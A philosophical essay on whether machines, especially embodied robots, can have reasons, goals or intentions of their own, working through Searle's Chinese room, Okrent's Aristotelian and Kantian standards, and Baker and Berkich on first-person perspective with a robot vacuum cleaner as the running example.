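# Whether embodied AI can have its own reasons to act, and the symbol grounding debate

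## What it would mean for a machine to have its own reason to act

Philosophers of mind and of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine can have its own reasons to act. Sceptics argue that a computer's symbols mean something only to the people who use it, and that its goals are the ones its designers gave it. Others reply that a body, a history of learning or a need to keep itself running could supply what a program alone lacks. The dispute dates back to at least 1980, when the philosopher John Searle published his Chinese room argument, and has since extended to robots, game-playing programs and language models. Much of it depends on what people mean by "reason", a word that can have several meanings even when applied to a household appliance.

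Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stops halfway across a carpet and drives back to its dock. There are several ways to explain why. Its battery voltage had dropped below a limit. Its manufacturer had programmed it to switch from cleaning to docking at that limit, because customers dislike finding it with a flat battery. Its estimate of the remaining charge, a number stored in its memory, had fallen to 14 percent. These explanations can all be true at once without implying that going back mattered to the robot. That would follow from a further explanation, that the robot was about to run flat and this counted, for the robot, in favour of going back.

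### Kinds of reason

Constantine Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes two kinds of cause. The program is a structuring cause because it set the robot up to dock when its charge is low. The triggering cause is what happens around the robot or, in this case, inside its battery. Both are reasons why the robot behaves as it does, but neither is yet a reason for which it does so. Sandis illustrates the difference with a missed lecture. If he overslept, that explains his absence, but it was not a consideration he acted on. If he goes to his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he does act on that consideration. Sandis calls such considerations agential reasons and asks whether robots can act on any.

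Many philosophers of action now distinguish three kinds of reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates with Othello. An explanatory reason explains an act. A motivating reason is the consideration on which the agent acts. A normative reason favours the act, whether or not the agent notices it. Iago persuades Othello that Desdemona is unfaithful, and Othello kills her. The explanatory reason is that Othello believes she is unfaithful. His motivating reason is the supposed infidelity itself, since he is thinking about what he believes she has done, not about his own beliefs. There is no normative reason for the killing, because Desdemona is faithful, and infidelity would hardly favour murder anyway.

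A robot vacuum cleaner with a faulty gauge is in a similar position. Its battery is full, but its stored estimate is 10 percent, so it stops cleaning and docks. The estimate explains why the robot docks, but nothing favours docking. It is disputed whether the robot also has a motivating reason. It has one only if the false reading amounts to the robot's taking its charge to be low, and perhaps also taking low charge to be a reason to dock.

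Donald Davidson held that when people act for a reason, there is, from their own point of view, something to be said for the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this idea with an example adapted from Warren Quinn: a man turns on a radio out of a brute disposition to do so, seeing nothing good in it, and he does not seem to act for a reason. A robot that docks because its program sends it there seems much like Quinn's man. If it does not act for a reason, then it does not act intentionally either, on the view that Davidson and Elizabeth Anscombe at first held, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency describes as identifying the two. But if the agent must judge that something favours the act, the condition may exclude animals and small children, who seem to have reasons without having the concept of one. Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, says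 more generally that philosophers have mostly taken deliberate human action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

### The Aristotelian and the Kantian standard

Philosophers have long disagreed about how much an agent must be able to do before it acts for a reason. Mark Okrent (2008), in *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, traces two answers, one to Aristotle and the other to Kant.

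On the Aristotelian standard, something acts for a reason only if it acts to achieve goals. Okrent compares a lion with an iron bar. Both respond to their surroundings, and the bar does so more reliably. It rusts whenever water vapour is present, while a lion that meets a buffalo may crouch, circle or do nothing. Okrent argues that only the lion perceives, because her responses serve an end. If she is hunting and sees that the buffalo is upwind, she hides in the long grass, but if she isn't hungry, she doesn't bother. Her behaviour also depends on where she takes the buffalo to be, and she can be wrong about that.

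Okrent concludes from this that there is a reason for an agent to do something only if doing it would help achieve one of the agent's goals. The agent has a reason of its own only if the act would help in the situation as the agent perceives it. The lion doesn't have to reflect that she has a reason, but she does need goals, which Okrent thinks come from the life she leads. If the right food doesn't reach her stomach, she dies and can no longer do the things that bring it there.

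The Kantian standard is much stricter. An agent acts for a reason only if it represents a principle to itself, accepts the principle as binding and acts because of that acceptance. Okrent gives the example of his patience with his teenage daughter. He meets the standard if he is loving towards her because he acknowledges that he is a parent and that parents ought to act this way. Later philosophers in this tradition, including Robert Brandom, add that only language can make a principle explicit, so a creature without language never acts for reasons in the strict sense. They also hold, as Okrent does, that the content of a belief or desire depends on its role in explaining action by reasons. On their view, then, the lion has no real beliefs or desires, and the people watching her only talk as if she wanted the buffalo.

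Okrent replies that the Kantian standard cannot stand alone because, as Wittgenstein argued, no rule settles its own application. If acting for a reason always meant accepting an explicit rule, applying that rule would require a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and so on without end. Some acts must therefore be subject to a norm that the agent does not represent. Brandom proposes that members of a group set such norms by correcting one another, before anybody can put the norms into words. But correction works through reward and punishment, and Okrent argues that a reward cannot simply be whatever reinforces behaviour. If it were, everything a creature did after its training would be a product of the training and so would accord with the rule, and nobody could ever break the rule. To leave room for mistakes, rewarding a creature has to mean giving it what it wants or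 needs, and only a creature with goals wants or needs anything.

The regress is hard to avoid. The final step is less secure, because Okrent reaches it by elimination. Brandom mentions another possibility, that reward and punishment consist in granting rights and assigning obligations. Okrent objects only that nobody has yet explained how this would work without assuming the norms it is meant to explain. If the argument holds, a machine that could recite a principle and stick to it would still need goals to have a reason to act.

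### Four tests

Okrent's definition has several parts, and a machine might have some without the others. Four tests separate them.

The test of *own meaning* concerns intentionality, the property of being about something. The word "Paris" on a road sign has derived intentionality because it stands for the city only by people reading it that way. A traveller's thought of Paris has original intentionality if, as most people assume, it is about the city without anyone reading it. A system passes when the content of its states does not depend on an outside interpreter. The vacuum cleaner's "14" is a percentage because an engineer chose to count in percentages. But the battery changes that number, and the number sends the robot home, without anyone reading it, whereas a road sign has no such effect without a reader. Stevan Harnad uses the term "symbol grounding" for whatever connects a system's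 symbols to the things they stand for without a human interpreter supplying the connection. The battery gauge is the vacuum cleaner's best case for passing the test, but whether it provides even partial grounding is disputed.

A system's goal is its own if the standard for success comes from the system's history or organisation, and not only from what a designer or user wants. The vacuum cleaner does badly on this test. Someone at the manufacturer picked the docking threshold, and a software update could raise it to 50 percent or remove it. Without the threshold, the robot would run flat without having failed at anything it was trying to do. In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich describes the sceptic's more general objection that the design specification fixes what an artefact is for, so even the Mars rovers merely extend the agency of their builders.

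That conclusion is too quick if it is meant to cover every possible machine. Aristotle thought that a fetus develops towards an end although no one designed its path, so an end does not require a designer. Whether a thing with a designer can also have ends of its own is a separate question. Okrent's 1996 article is titled *Why the Mind Isn't a Program (But Some Digital Computer Might Have a Mind)*, which suggests that Okrent did not think being a computer settles the question.

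A system has a *stake* if success or failure makes the system itself better or worse off. When a robot vacuum cleaner's battery runs flat, its owner is inconvenienced, but the robot works as before once somebody carries it to the dock. A lion that fails to feed itself starves. Justin Garson, reviewing Okrent's later book *Nature and Normativity* (2018), summarizes its thesis as the claim that norms, the standards by which something can go right or wrong, are based on an organism's need to perpetuate itself. On that view, a system must have a stake before it can have goals, so a machine without a stake could have no goal of its own. Stakes and goals still need separate tests, because people pursue ends in which they have no obvious stake, such as paying for an observatory that will open after their death.

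To be *responsive to reasons*, a system must be able to treat a consideration as counting for or against an act and change what it does accordingly. Considerations compete. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason to keep quiet. The simplest vacuum cleaner compares one number with one limit. A more sophisticated one might estimate whether it has enough charge to clean the remaining two square metres, and finish them if it does. This is a little closer to responding to reasons, but it is hard to say which further addition would be enough. Okrent suggests a rough criterion in a footnote, that agents that act for reasons adapt flexibly to new conditions and correct their mistakes as mistakes. A robot that keeps driving to its dock's old location after someone has moved the dock does not meet this criterion.

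A machine that passed all four would have a grounded reason to act, meaning a consideration that the machine itself understands and that counts for it because of a goal of its own.

A plant meets some of these tests without meeting others. A bean shoot grows towards the light, no gardener set the standard by which that growth succeeds, and if it fails, the plant dies. So the plant has a goal and, in the sense defined here, a stake. But it has no symbols whose meaning anyone could ask about, and Okrent places plants, along with wasps, among the things that act for ends without being responsive to reasons. The vacuum cleaner is nearly the opposite case, because it stores numbers that track the world and makes crude comparisons between them but has no stake in the outcome.

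Everyday speech often describes machines as if they had goals or beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of "heat-seeking" missiles and a thermostat that "mistakenly" turns on the furnace when dry ice is held to its sensor. Searle replied that water flowing downhill also seems to seek, ingeniously, the line of least resistance. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) proposes a more disciplined test, inspired by Daniel Dennett, of whether there are good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. There are hardly any such reasons for the vacuum cleaner, since voltage, threshold and program explain everything it does.

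The answer to List's question could well be yes for more complicated machines, but that would still leave open whose goals the explanation relies on. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on Okrent's *Rational Animals* makes the point against Dennett that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires has already assigned goals to that type of agent. The thermostat makes a mistake only if its job is to keep the room at a set temperature, and that goal is the householder's.

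### Consciousness

Feeling is not a criterion in any of the four tests. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, is a further question, though some philosophers deny that we can separate it from the question of reasons.

In *How Are Robots' Reasons for Action Grounded?*, Bryony Pierce (2018) argues that a robot without consciousness can have reasons only indirectly, through the feelings of its programmers or users. She traces each reason for an action back to a further reason. A cleaning robot docks to recharge, and it recharges so that it can go on cleaning. It cleans because its owner finds a dirty floor unpleasant. On Pierce's account, the chain ends there because an unpleasant feeling needs no further justification for the person who has it.

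The chain fits the vacuum cleaner very well, but it has a gap as a general argument, because feeling is not the only thing that could end it. On Okrent's account, the questions about the lion end with what she needs to stay alive, whatever hunger feels like to her. Pierce can reply that a need nobody feels justifies nothing to anyone. But that reply assumes that a reason must justify itself to its owner from the inside, which is not required under the Aristotelian standard.

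Jen Semler (2025), by contrast, argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a being without consciousness could act, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. She concludes that such a being could act for moral reasons and bear responsibility. But her list of capacities does not include having something at stake, so one could accept that a machine without feelings might have all of them and still hold that nothing can go badly for it.

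## Searle's Chinese room, and the same room inside a robot

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. Readers will infer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, using a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Some people held that a computer running such a program literally understands the story. Searle (1980) called this view strong AI and set out to refute it in *Minds, brains, and programs*. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for testing theories about the mind.

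Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look to him like meaningless squiggles. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters across batches by shape alone and for choosing which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a "script", the second a "story", the third "questions", the characters he returns "answers" and the rules a "program".

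After a while he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. Both sets of answers look equally good from outside, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Searle concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand its stories either, since it has nothing he lacks when he works on the Chinese.

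According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle put the reasoning into three premises in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. They operate on symbols by their form, whatever the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. A thought is about something.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.

It follows that a program alone neither amounts to a mind nor suffices for one. The room is meant to support the premise about syntax, because the man in it has all the rules for manipulating the symbols and still doesn't know what they mean.

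### Wants and intentions

Although the story is about understanding, Searle means his argument to cover intentionality in general. He says in a note that desires and intentions, like beliefs, are intentional states because they are directed at things or states of affairs. A desire for a hamburger has to be about hamburgers, so if a program's symbols are not about hamburgers, nothing the program does with them can amount to wanting one.

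In Searle's 1990 version of the argument in Scientific American, the people outside hand in characters that mean "What's your favorite color?" The man follows the rules and hands back characters that mean his favourite is blue. He may well prefer green, and he doesn't know that anyone has asked him about colours.

The argument is therefore mainly about whether symbols mean anything to the machine itself, and it applies to wants only because wants have content. If a machine could have a goal without representing anything, as the bean shoot does, the Chinese room would be evidence only against the machine's wanting or intending to reach that goal, not against its having the goal.

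### The robot reply

Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, or heard about them from people who have, but the man in the room has only Chinese characters. An obvious remedy, which Searle heard at Yale, is to put the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see, walk about, hammer nails and eat. Margaret Boden, Tim Crane, Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor have all endorsed some version of this robot reply.

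The reply is much stronger when it relies on externalism than when it claims only that a robot behaves more like a person than a desktop computer does. Externalism, a theory of meaning that was gaining support at about the time Searle published, holds that a state represents something by being causally connected to it in the right way. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat from the start, with a computer feeding it a simulated world, could not use the word "vat" to refer to vats, because its use of the word would lack the right causal connection to them. By the same reasoning, if hamburgers reliably produce a certain symbol in a robot, and that symbol guides what the robot does with hamburgers, the symbol could refer to hamburgers without anybody interpreting it. Two computers running the same program could then have symbols with different meanings if only one of them was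 in a robot.

Searle replies that anyone who argues this way has already given up strong AI, since they now need causal relations with the outside world as well as a program. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that a robot can't have intentional states. To argue that, he puts the room inside the robot. Some of the characters that reach the man now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out work the motors in its arms and legs, but he knows neither of these things and is still matching shapes by rules. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states at all, and that it moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

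The robot version shows that a camera doesn't let the man see, but externalists never claimed it would. Suppose he sits inside the robot vacuum cleaner, reads "14" on a slip of paper, looks up the rule for numbers below 15 and pulls a lever that sends the robot back to its dock. He has no idea that the number has anything to do with a battery. Whether it does depends on the wiring from the battery to the slip, not on what he knows. If a causal connection of this kind can give a symbol meaning, the symbol has that meaning whether or not he knows it. If it can't, the reason must be something other than his ignorance.

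Fodor made much the same objection in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that Searle had shown a little man in the robot's head is not the right causal link between its symbols and the world, but had wrongly inferred that no causal link would be right. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right link was.

Fodor later went further, arguing that in a real computer each symbol must directly cause the next, so a man who reads the rules and chooses to follow them is not running the program. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism anyone had made of the argument. Searle has the better case this time, because Alan Turing wrote a chess program for a person to carry out by hand, and it would be odd to say that the person was not carrying it out. But Fodor's earlier objection doesn't depend on this one.

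### Does the man's ignorance settle the matter?

Searle draws a conclusion about the robot from what he knows about the man. People had already objected to the same step in the original argument with the systems reply, which holds that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters. Defenders of this reply claim that the whole system understands, without claiming that the man does, since his role is like that of a computer's processor.

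Searle replies by imagining that the man memorizes the rules and the stores of characters, does all the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know which character means "hamburger". Searle also finds it absurd that combining a man who doesn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could produce something that does.

Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the claim was that the whole system had powers the man lacked, and that nobody had claimed the paper gave the man new powers. He thought Searle was making a category mistake, treating a thing of one kind as though it were of another.

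Searle needs two inferences, and neither is valid in general. In the original room the man is part of the system, so Searle has to argue from what a part fails to understand to what the whole fails to understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English, although the whole brain does. Once the man has memorized the rules, the system is part of him, so Searle has to argue from what the man fails to understand to what a part of him fails to understand. Jack Copeland's counterexample is that parts of our brains may solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although most cricketers can't solve them.

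David Cole asks what would happen if people outside asked the room personal questions, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese answers would not give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his beliefs and desires would not influence them. Cole infers that if running the program produces any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone other than Searle, whose beliefs and desires come from the program and its database. His questions don't show that any such person exists, but they do explain why asking Searle is a poor way to find out whether one does.

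The same difficulty arises for action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it looking up symbols. The man inside isn't guilty, because he isn't the one doing it. Searle would agree, since he says the man doesn't intend to move the robot's arm, but he thinks nobody else intends it either. The man would be innocent whether the robot had smashed the city for reasons of its own or was no more an agent than a lorry whose brakes had failed.

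Searle's better objection to the systems reply is that it gives no reason to believe the system understands. The only evidence is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He adds that a stomach can also be described as taking in information, processing it by a program and producing an output, and nobody thinks stomachs understand. The objection is a good reason not to conclude that the room understands Chinese, but it doesn't help Searle prove that the room can't, which is what he set out to do.

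Externalists can offer a reason for treating a robot differently from a stomach, which is that the robot's symbols track things in the world. But they face a similar problem with thermostats. A thermostat tracks the temperature, and the computer scientist John McCarthy said in 1979 that thermostats have beliefs. Searle thinks that any theory that implies this is refuted by it. An externalist who agrees with him about thermostats has to explain what else a causal connection needs to give a symbol meaning.

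### A program and a running machine

The argument does succeed against strong AI as Searle defined it, and the vacuum cleaner example shows why. The same program could run in a machine where the number came from a water tank instead of a battery, so the program alone would not determine whether the number was about charge or water. Many of Searle's critics accept this. Fodor granted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. Crane thought that the room alone could not understand Chinese, but that some meaning might arise if the outside world affected the room.

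Others think that symbols can get their meaning from one another. A state of a computer might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", which are linked to many more. William Rapaport has long defended a view of this kind. Its defenders have to explain why the network could not equally be about something else that fits the same pattern of links.

Searle's conclusion is about a program by itself, but a running computer is more than a program. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The mistake is to assume that the cake must lack whatever the recipe lacks. Similarly, a robot might have something its program lacks, and the Chinese room doesn't rule out that this includes meaning of its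 own. Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle against the systems reply, later proposed connecting symbols to the world through the senses, and Vincent Müller restated the symbol grounding problem.

Searle considers a robot that behaves just like a human being and has a computer in its skull simulating every synapse of a human brain. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to the robot if we knew nothing more about it. But once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, he says, we would regard it as an ingenious dummy. By contrast, he says we attribute intentionality to dogs and monkeys because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that their bodies are made of similar stuff to our own.

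But we could also learn how a dog's brain works. Ray Kurzweil objects that brains succeed by manipulating concentrations of neurotransmitters, which are as meaningless in themselves as the symbols in the room. If we would conclude that the robot is a dummy once we fully understood its mechanism, it is hard to see why we wouldn't conclude the same about ourselves once we fully understood our neurons. Searle needs a difference between the two mechanisms, and his answer is what he calls the causal powers of the brain.

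### Causal powers

Searle thinks machines can have minds, because brains are machines and they think. In his view, an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too, and perhaps so could one built on some other chemistry. He says Martians might have intentionality even though their brains are made of different stuff, and he treats this as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis is possible without chlorophyll. But he denies that anything could acquire a mind merely by running the right program. Simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't leave anyone drenched, and simulating lactation doesn't produce milk. He thinks simulating understanding doesn't produce understanding either.

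To show that even a simulated brain would not be enough for understanding, Searle replaces the rulebook with a set of water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in the brain of a Chinese speaker, and the man opens and closes valves as the program directs to produce the answer. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern in which the neurons fire but not the causal properties by which the neurons produce understanding.

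Searle never says which of the brain's properties produce intentionality. He writes in his abstract that anything capable of producing intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, but he calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it, and it doesn't help decide whether a particular robot has those powers. Boden and Steven Pinker suggest that neurons matter because of how they are connected and what information they carry. If so, a machine with the same organization would have the same powers. Searle's only argument against this is the water pipes, where he can no longer rely on the man knowing from the inside that he doesn't understand and has to rely instead on the intuition that plumbing can't understand.

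Searle returned to the subject in a 2014 review essay, "What Your Computer Can't Know". A passage reproduced in a blog post, *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* (2017), compares an artificial brain to an artificial heart. An artificial heart needs no muscle tissue, but it has to pump blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Searle says we don't yet know how much of the brain's biochemistry an artificial brain would have to copy.

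Engineers could build an artificial heart without muscle because they knew what a heart is for and could check whether the blood was moving. Searle says that an artificial brain must produce consciousness, but he won't accept its behaviour as evidence of this, and he offers no other test.

Zenon Pylyshyn challenged the same point in 1980. If surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that had exactly the same inputs and outputs, you would go on talking just as you do now. But if Searle is right that the material matters and chips are the wrong material, at some stage you would stop meaning anything by what you said. Searle could accept this, but he would then also have to accept that whether you meant what you said made no difference to anything you said or did.

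### Motivation

Searle applied his views to machines and goals in the 2014 essay, which reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and one other book. He wrote that superintelligent computers would not rise up and kill us of their own accord because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes the passage along with Searle's reason for it. Searle argued that fear of a malicious machine assumes its malice is real, and that malice cannot be real without consciousness.

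The man in Searle's Chinese room is conscious throughout, but he doesn't know what the characters mean. This doesn't show that a machine can't have motives of its own. To reach that conclusion, Searle needs the further premise that only something at least potentially conscious can have intentional states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the 1980 argument does not directly support his move from understanding to consciousness.

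The essay also makes an argument that would apply even to a computer in a robot. When a person adds 2 and 2, Searle says, the addition is really taking place, whatever anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only goes through a series of electrical states, which count as addition because some conscious being can interpret them that way. He calls this kind of computation observer-relative. If he is right, a machine's computation depends on an observer's interpretation, and so would any goal that consisted in computing something.

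Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle was also reviewing, objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that a fact can depend on a relation without being up to an observer. Whether something is food depends on the animal that eats it as well as on the substance, but sand is never food. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems can't think or know, but his point still applies to computers. Searle had claimed that one could interpret even the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Chalmers and Ned Block reply that a real computer, unlike the wall, would also have gone through the different states the program requires if the input had been different. The vacuum cleaner meets this condition too, since it would have gone on cleaning if the battery reading had been higher.

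Hibbard's own objection is that a machine's danger lies in its behaviour, whether or not there is any real malice behind it. A computer that ran the whole world economy could do enormous harm without being conscious. A participant in *Searle vs Bostrom crucial considerations for EA AI work*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that Searle has not shown that computers lack motivation in the sense Bostrom needs. Bostrom needs only a machine that steers events towards some outcome and makes people suffer as a result. Both objections are sound as far as safety goes, but Searle could accept them and still deny that the machine wants the outcome or has any reason of its own to bring it about.

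## Two arguments that no program can produce an intention or a want

Searle's case against machine motives depends on what symbols mean and on consciousness. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. She was willing to suppose that a computer can have thoughts, at least in the weak sense of internal states with content, such as the thought that 2 + 2 = 4. But she thought it could never think of itself as "I", and she argued that an agent must be able to do this to intend anything. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, argued in *Machine wanting* (2013) that no amount of logic can produce a want. A machine that could neither intend nor want anything would have no reason of its own to act, even if its symbols had meaning.

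### Baker's argument

Baker's argument has three premises:

1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. Forming intentions requires an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents. Baker treats the first premise as a definition. She relies for the second on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend something is to be disposed to think, and endorse, a thought of the form "I shall do A". Someone can intend to get to a lecture on time without ever putting the thought into words, even silently. But the thought has to connect the act with the thinker, and the thinker has to appear in it as "I".

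Baker uses a story about a New York multimillionaire called J. Johnson to show that no name can replace "I". Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont with no memory of his earlier life. He ekes out a living on a sheep farm and reads in the newspaper about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy but not that he himself is. Then he wins the Vermont lottery, and at about the same time the newspaper reports that J. Johnson's business empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and J. Johnson is not. Since he can believe "J. Johnson is wealthy" without believing "I am wealthy", and the reverse, these are different beliefs, although they are about the same man.

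The difference affects what he does. Suppose the farmer reads in the newspaper that J. Johnson has to appear in court on Monday. He may agree that J. Johnson ought to go, but still stay with his sheep.

A computer can print "I am in state S", and the "I" will refer to the computer. Baker thinks this is no more evidence of a first-person perspective than the label "Don't drink me" on a bottle of poison. She also refuses to name a test that a machine could pass to prove her wrong. Any such test would have to rely on a third-person description of the machine, and she takes the Johnson story to show that no such description is enough to establish a first-person perspective.

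Baker argues that nobody could program a first-person perspective. A program transforms information according to rules, and she says no rule leads from third-person information about yourself to a first-person thought. Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. People do sometimes draw such conclusions, but under such varied conditions that Baker thinks it futile to look for rules. They also need some first-person beliefs to start from. She concludes that people don't get a first-person perspective by inferring it from thoughts that lack one.

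Baker argues that better hardware would not succeed where programming fails, because machines can always make a kind of mistake that people cannot. If Smith complains of heartburn, she may really be having a mild heart attack, but she cannot be wrong about whether the sensation is hers or Ralph's. Baker then imagines a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q keeps the two apart when the answer requires a name, but whenever the answer requires "I", it answers as if it were R. She concludes that "I" is just one more name to a computer. A computer that scans itself is only scanning a unit that happens to be itself, much as a self-defrosting refrigerator defrosts a refrigerator that happens to be itself.

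### A robot that has forgotten its number

Baker is right that an inference to a conclusion about "I" needs a premise about "I". But on her own account people didn't get their first thoughts about "I" by inference, so a machine's inability to infer them doesn't count against it. She needs the further claim that a machine has only third-person information, which is doubtful even for a robot vacuum cleaner.

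Suppose a hotel owns twenty of these robots, and a central computer broadcasts the message "Unit 7 is low on charge". Unit 7 has lost the record of its own number, so it stores the message and goes on cleaning, like Johnson reading about the missing millionaire. Later its own gauge drops below 15 percent and it drives to its dock. The stored message and the gauge reading are about the same battery, but only the gauge reading sends the robot to its dock, and that reading doesn't identify the robot by name or number. The robot doesn't have to work out whose battery is low, because its gauge measures only its own battery.

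Baker claims that we can describe any state of a computer without the "he himself" that we need to describe Johnson's beliefs. But "unit 7 registers that unit 7 is low" fits both of the robot's states, so it leaves out the difference that explains the robot's behaviour. An engineer could tell the two states apart as the contents of two memory locations, but a neurologist who knew enough could likewise tell Johnson's two beliefs apart as two states of his brain. Q shows that a machine can misuse a word. Small children sometimes swap "I" and "you", and we don't conclude that they have mistaken themselves for their parents.

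None of this makes the vacuum cleaner self-conscious. Baker could say that intentions require a thought about oneself, which Johnson has, and that the vacuum cleaner has only a useful wire in its place.

### Berkich's reply

Don Berkich's *Machine Intentions* is partly a homage to Baker, but Berkich disputes that intentions require as much as she claims. He first strengthens her argument. Her premise that machines lack a first-person perspective leaves open whether some future machine might have one, whereas she claims in her title that computers *can't* act. So he changes the premise to say that machines necessarily lack such a perspective, and the conclusion to say they cannot be original agents. By analogy with original intentionality, an original agent is one whose agency doesn't merely derive from its designer's.

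In Berkich's reconstruction, Baker can reach the stronger conclusion only by holding that every machine has a designer and a program, that anything with a designer and a program works only by applying rules to discrete pieces of input, and that nothing that works only in this way is self-conscious. Berkich doesn't attack the claim about self-consciousness, because nobody has a good physical explanation of consciousness, and he thinks it would be foolish, for now, to claim that any robot is conscious. He argues that an agent can form intentions without being self-conscious, and that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow.

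He uses Donald Davidson's account of intention for the first point. On this account, someone does A with the intention of doing B if she has a favourable attitude towards doing B, believes that by doing A she will do B, and does A because of that attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the act in the right way. For example, Smith boards a plane marked "London", intending to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith noticing. Smith's attitude and belief caused him to board, and he ends up where he wanted to be, but only by luck.

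These conditions don't require the agent to think "I shall do A". Baker could object that Smith must still believe that *he himself* will get to London by boarding, which is a first-person belief. Berkich answers that the agent need only believe this *of* itself. That requires self-representation (some state that stands for the agent) but not self-consciousness.

The Johnson story shows that Berkich's reply is too weak. When the farmer reads that J. Johnson is due in court, he forms a belief about a man who is in fact himself, but the belief doesn't get him to court. A representation of oneself guides action only when it is connected to what one does, as the vacuum cleaner's gauge is connected to its wheels. A robot can have that sort of connection, so Berkich can repair his reply without appealing to self-consciousness.

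Most of the repair comes from Baker's later work. In a 2013 book that *Machine Intentions* quotes, she distinguishes a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. Her example of the rudimentary kind is a dog that buries a bone and later digs it up. The dog's reasoning is roughly "want bone, bone is buried over there, so dig over there." The dog needs no concept of itself, because it is automatically at the centre of its world. Baker attributes this perspective to infants and adult animals of other species, and thinks it is enough for a minimal kind of agency. Only persons have the robust perspective, in which one thinks of oneself as oneself.

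In 1981 Baker had said that dogs do things intentionally in a sense but can't formulate the thoughts that full agency requires. Once she allows minimal agents, only agents of a more demanding kind need an irreducible "I", and her original argument no longer excludes a robot that is an agent in the way a dog is. She also didn't think that being an artefact in itself ruled out agency. She wrote that technology was blurring the line between artefacts and natural objects, and gave examples such as rats that people steer through electrodes in their brains. Berkich complains that she never explains how a child gets from the rudimentary perspective to the robust one. The complaint is fair, because without an explanation it is hard to say what would prevent a machine from doing the same.

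He also thinks Baker treats every machine's program like the plastic disks that came with a wind-up toy car. Each disk had notches around its edge, and a lever turned the wheels whenever it dropped into a notch, so whoever cut the disk had settled the car's route. But the car could have an echo-locator and a disk that notched itself in response to obstacles. It could adjust the notches by trial and error as it got closer to or further from a target, or discard disks that left it stuck and use the rest as templates for new ones. Programmers have built machines that do the equivalent of all these things, and these machines use information that no programmer gave them.

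That doesn't yet answer Baker, because Oedipus also got his information from the world and still failed to draw the conclusion. The kind of information a sensor provides matters more. An echo-locator measures how far an obstacle is from the car that carries it, so the machine doesn't then have to identify that car as itself.

Berkich's real example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control told them where to go, but they mapped the ground themselves, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and picked one. He calls this intention-formation of the crudest sort, and admits that it would take further argument to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires at all. Desires are harder to establish than beliefs. A rover's map is at least a candidate for a belief about which route leads to the target, but Davidson's account also requires a favourable attitude towards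 getting there, and only the people at mission control clearly had one.

### McShea on wanting

If you are standing in the rain without shelter, it follows that you will get wet, but not that you mind. On his web page *Teleology*, McShea gives a more extreme example, in which a bear charges a purely logical being in the woods. The being works out that the bear will knock it down and eat it, but does nothing because it doesn't care. An ordinary person would be terrified because of how the human brain works, not because fear follows from the facts.

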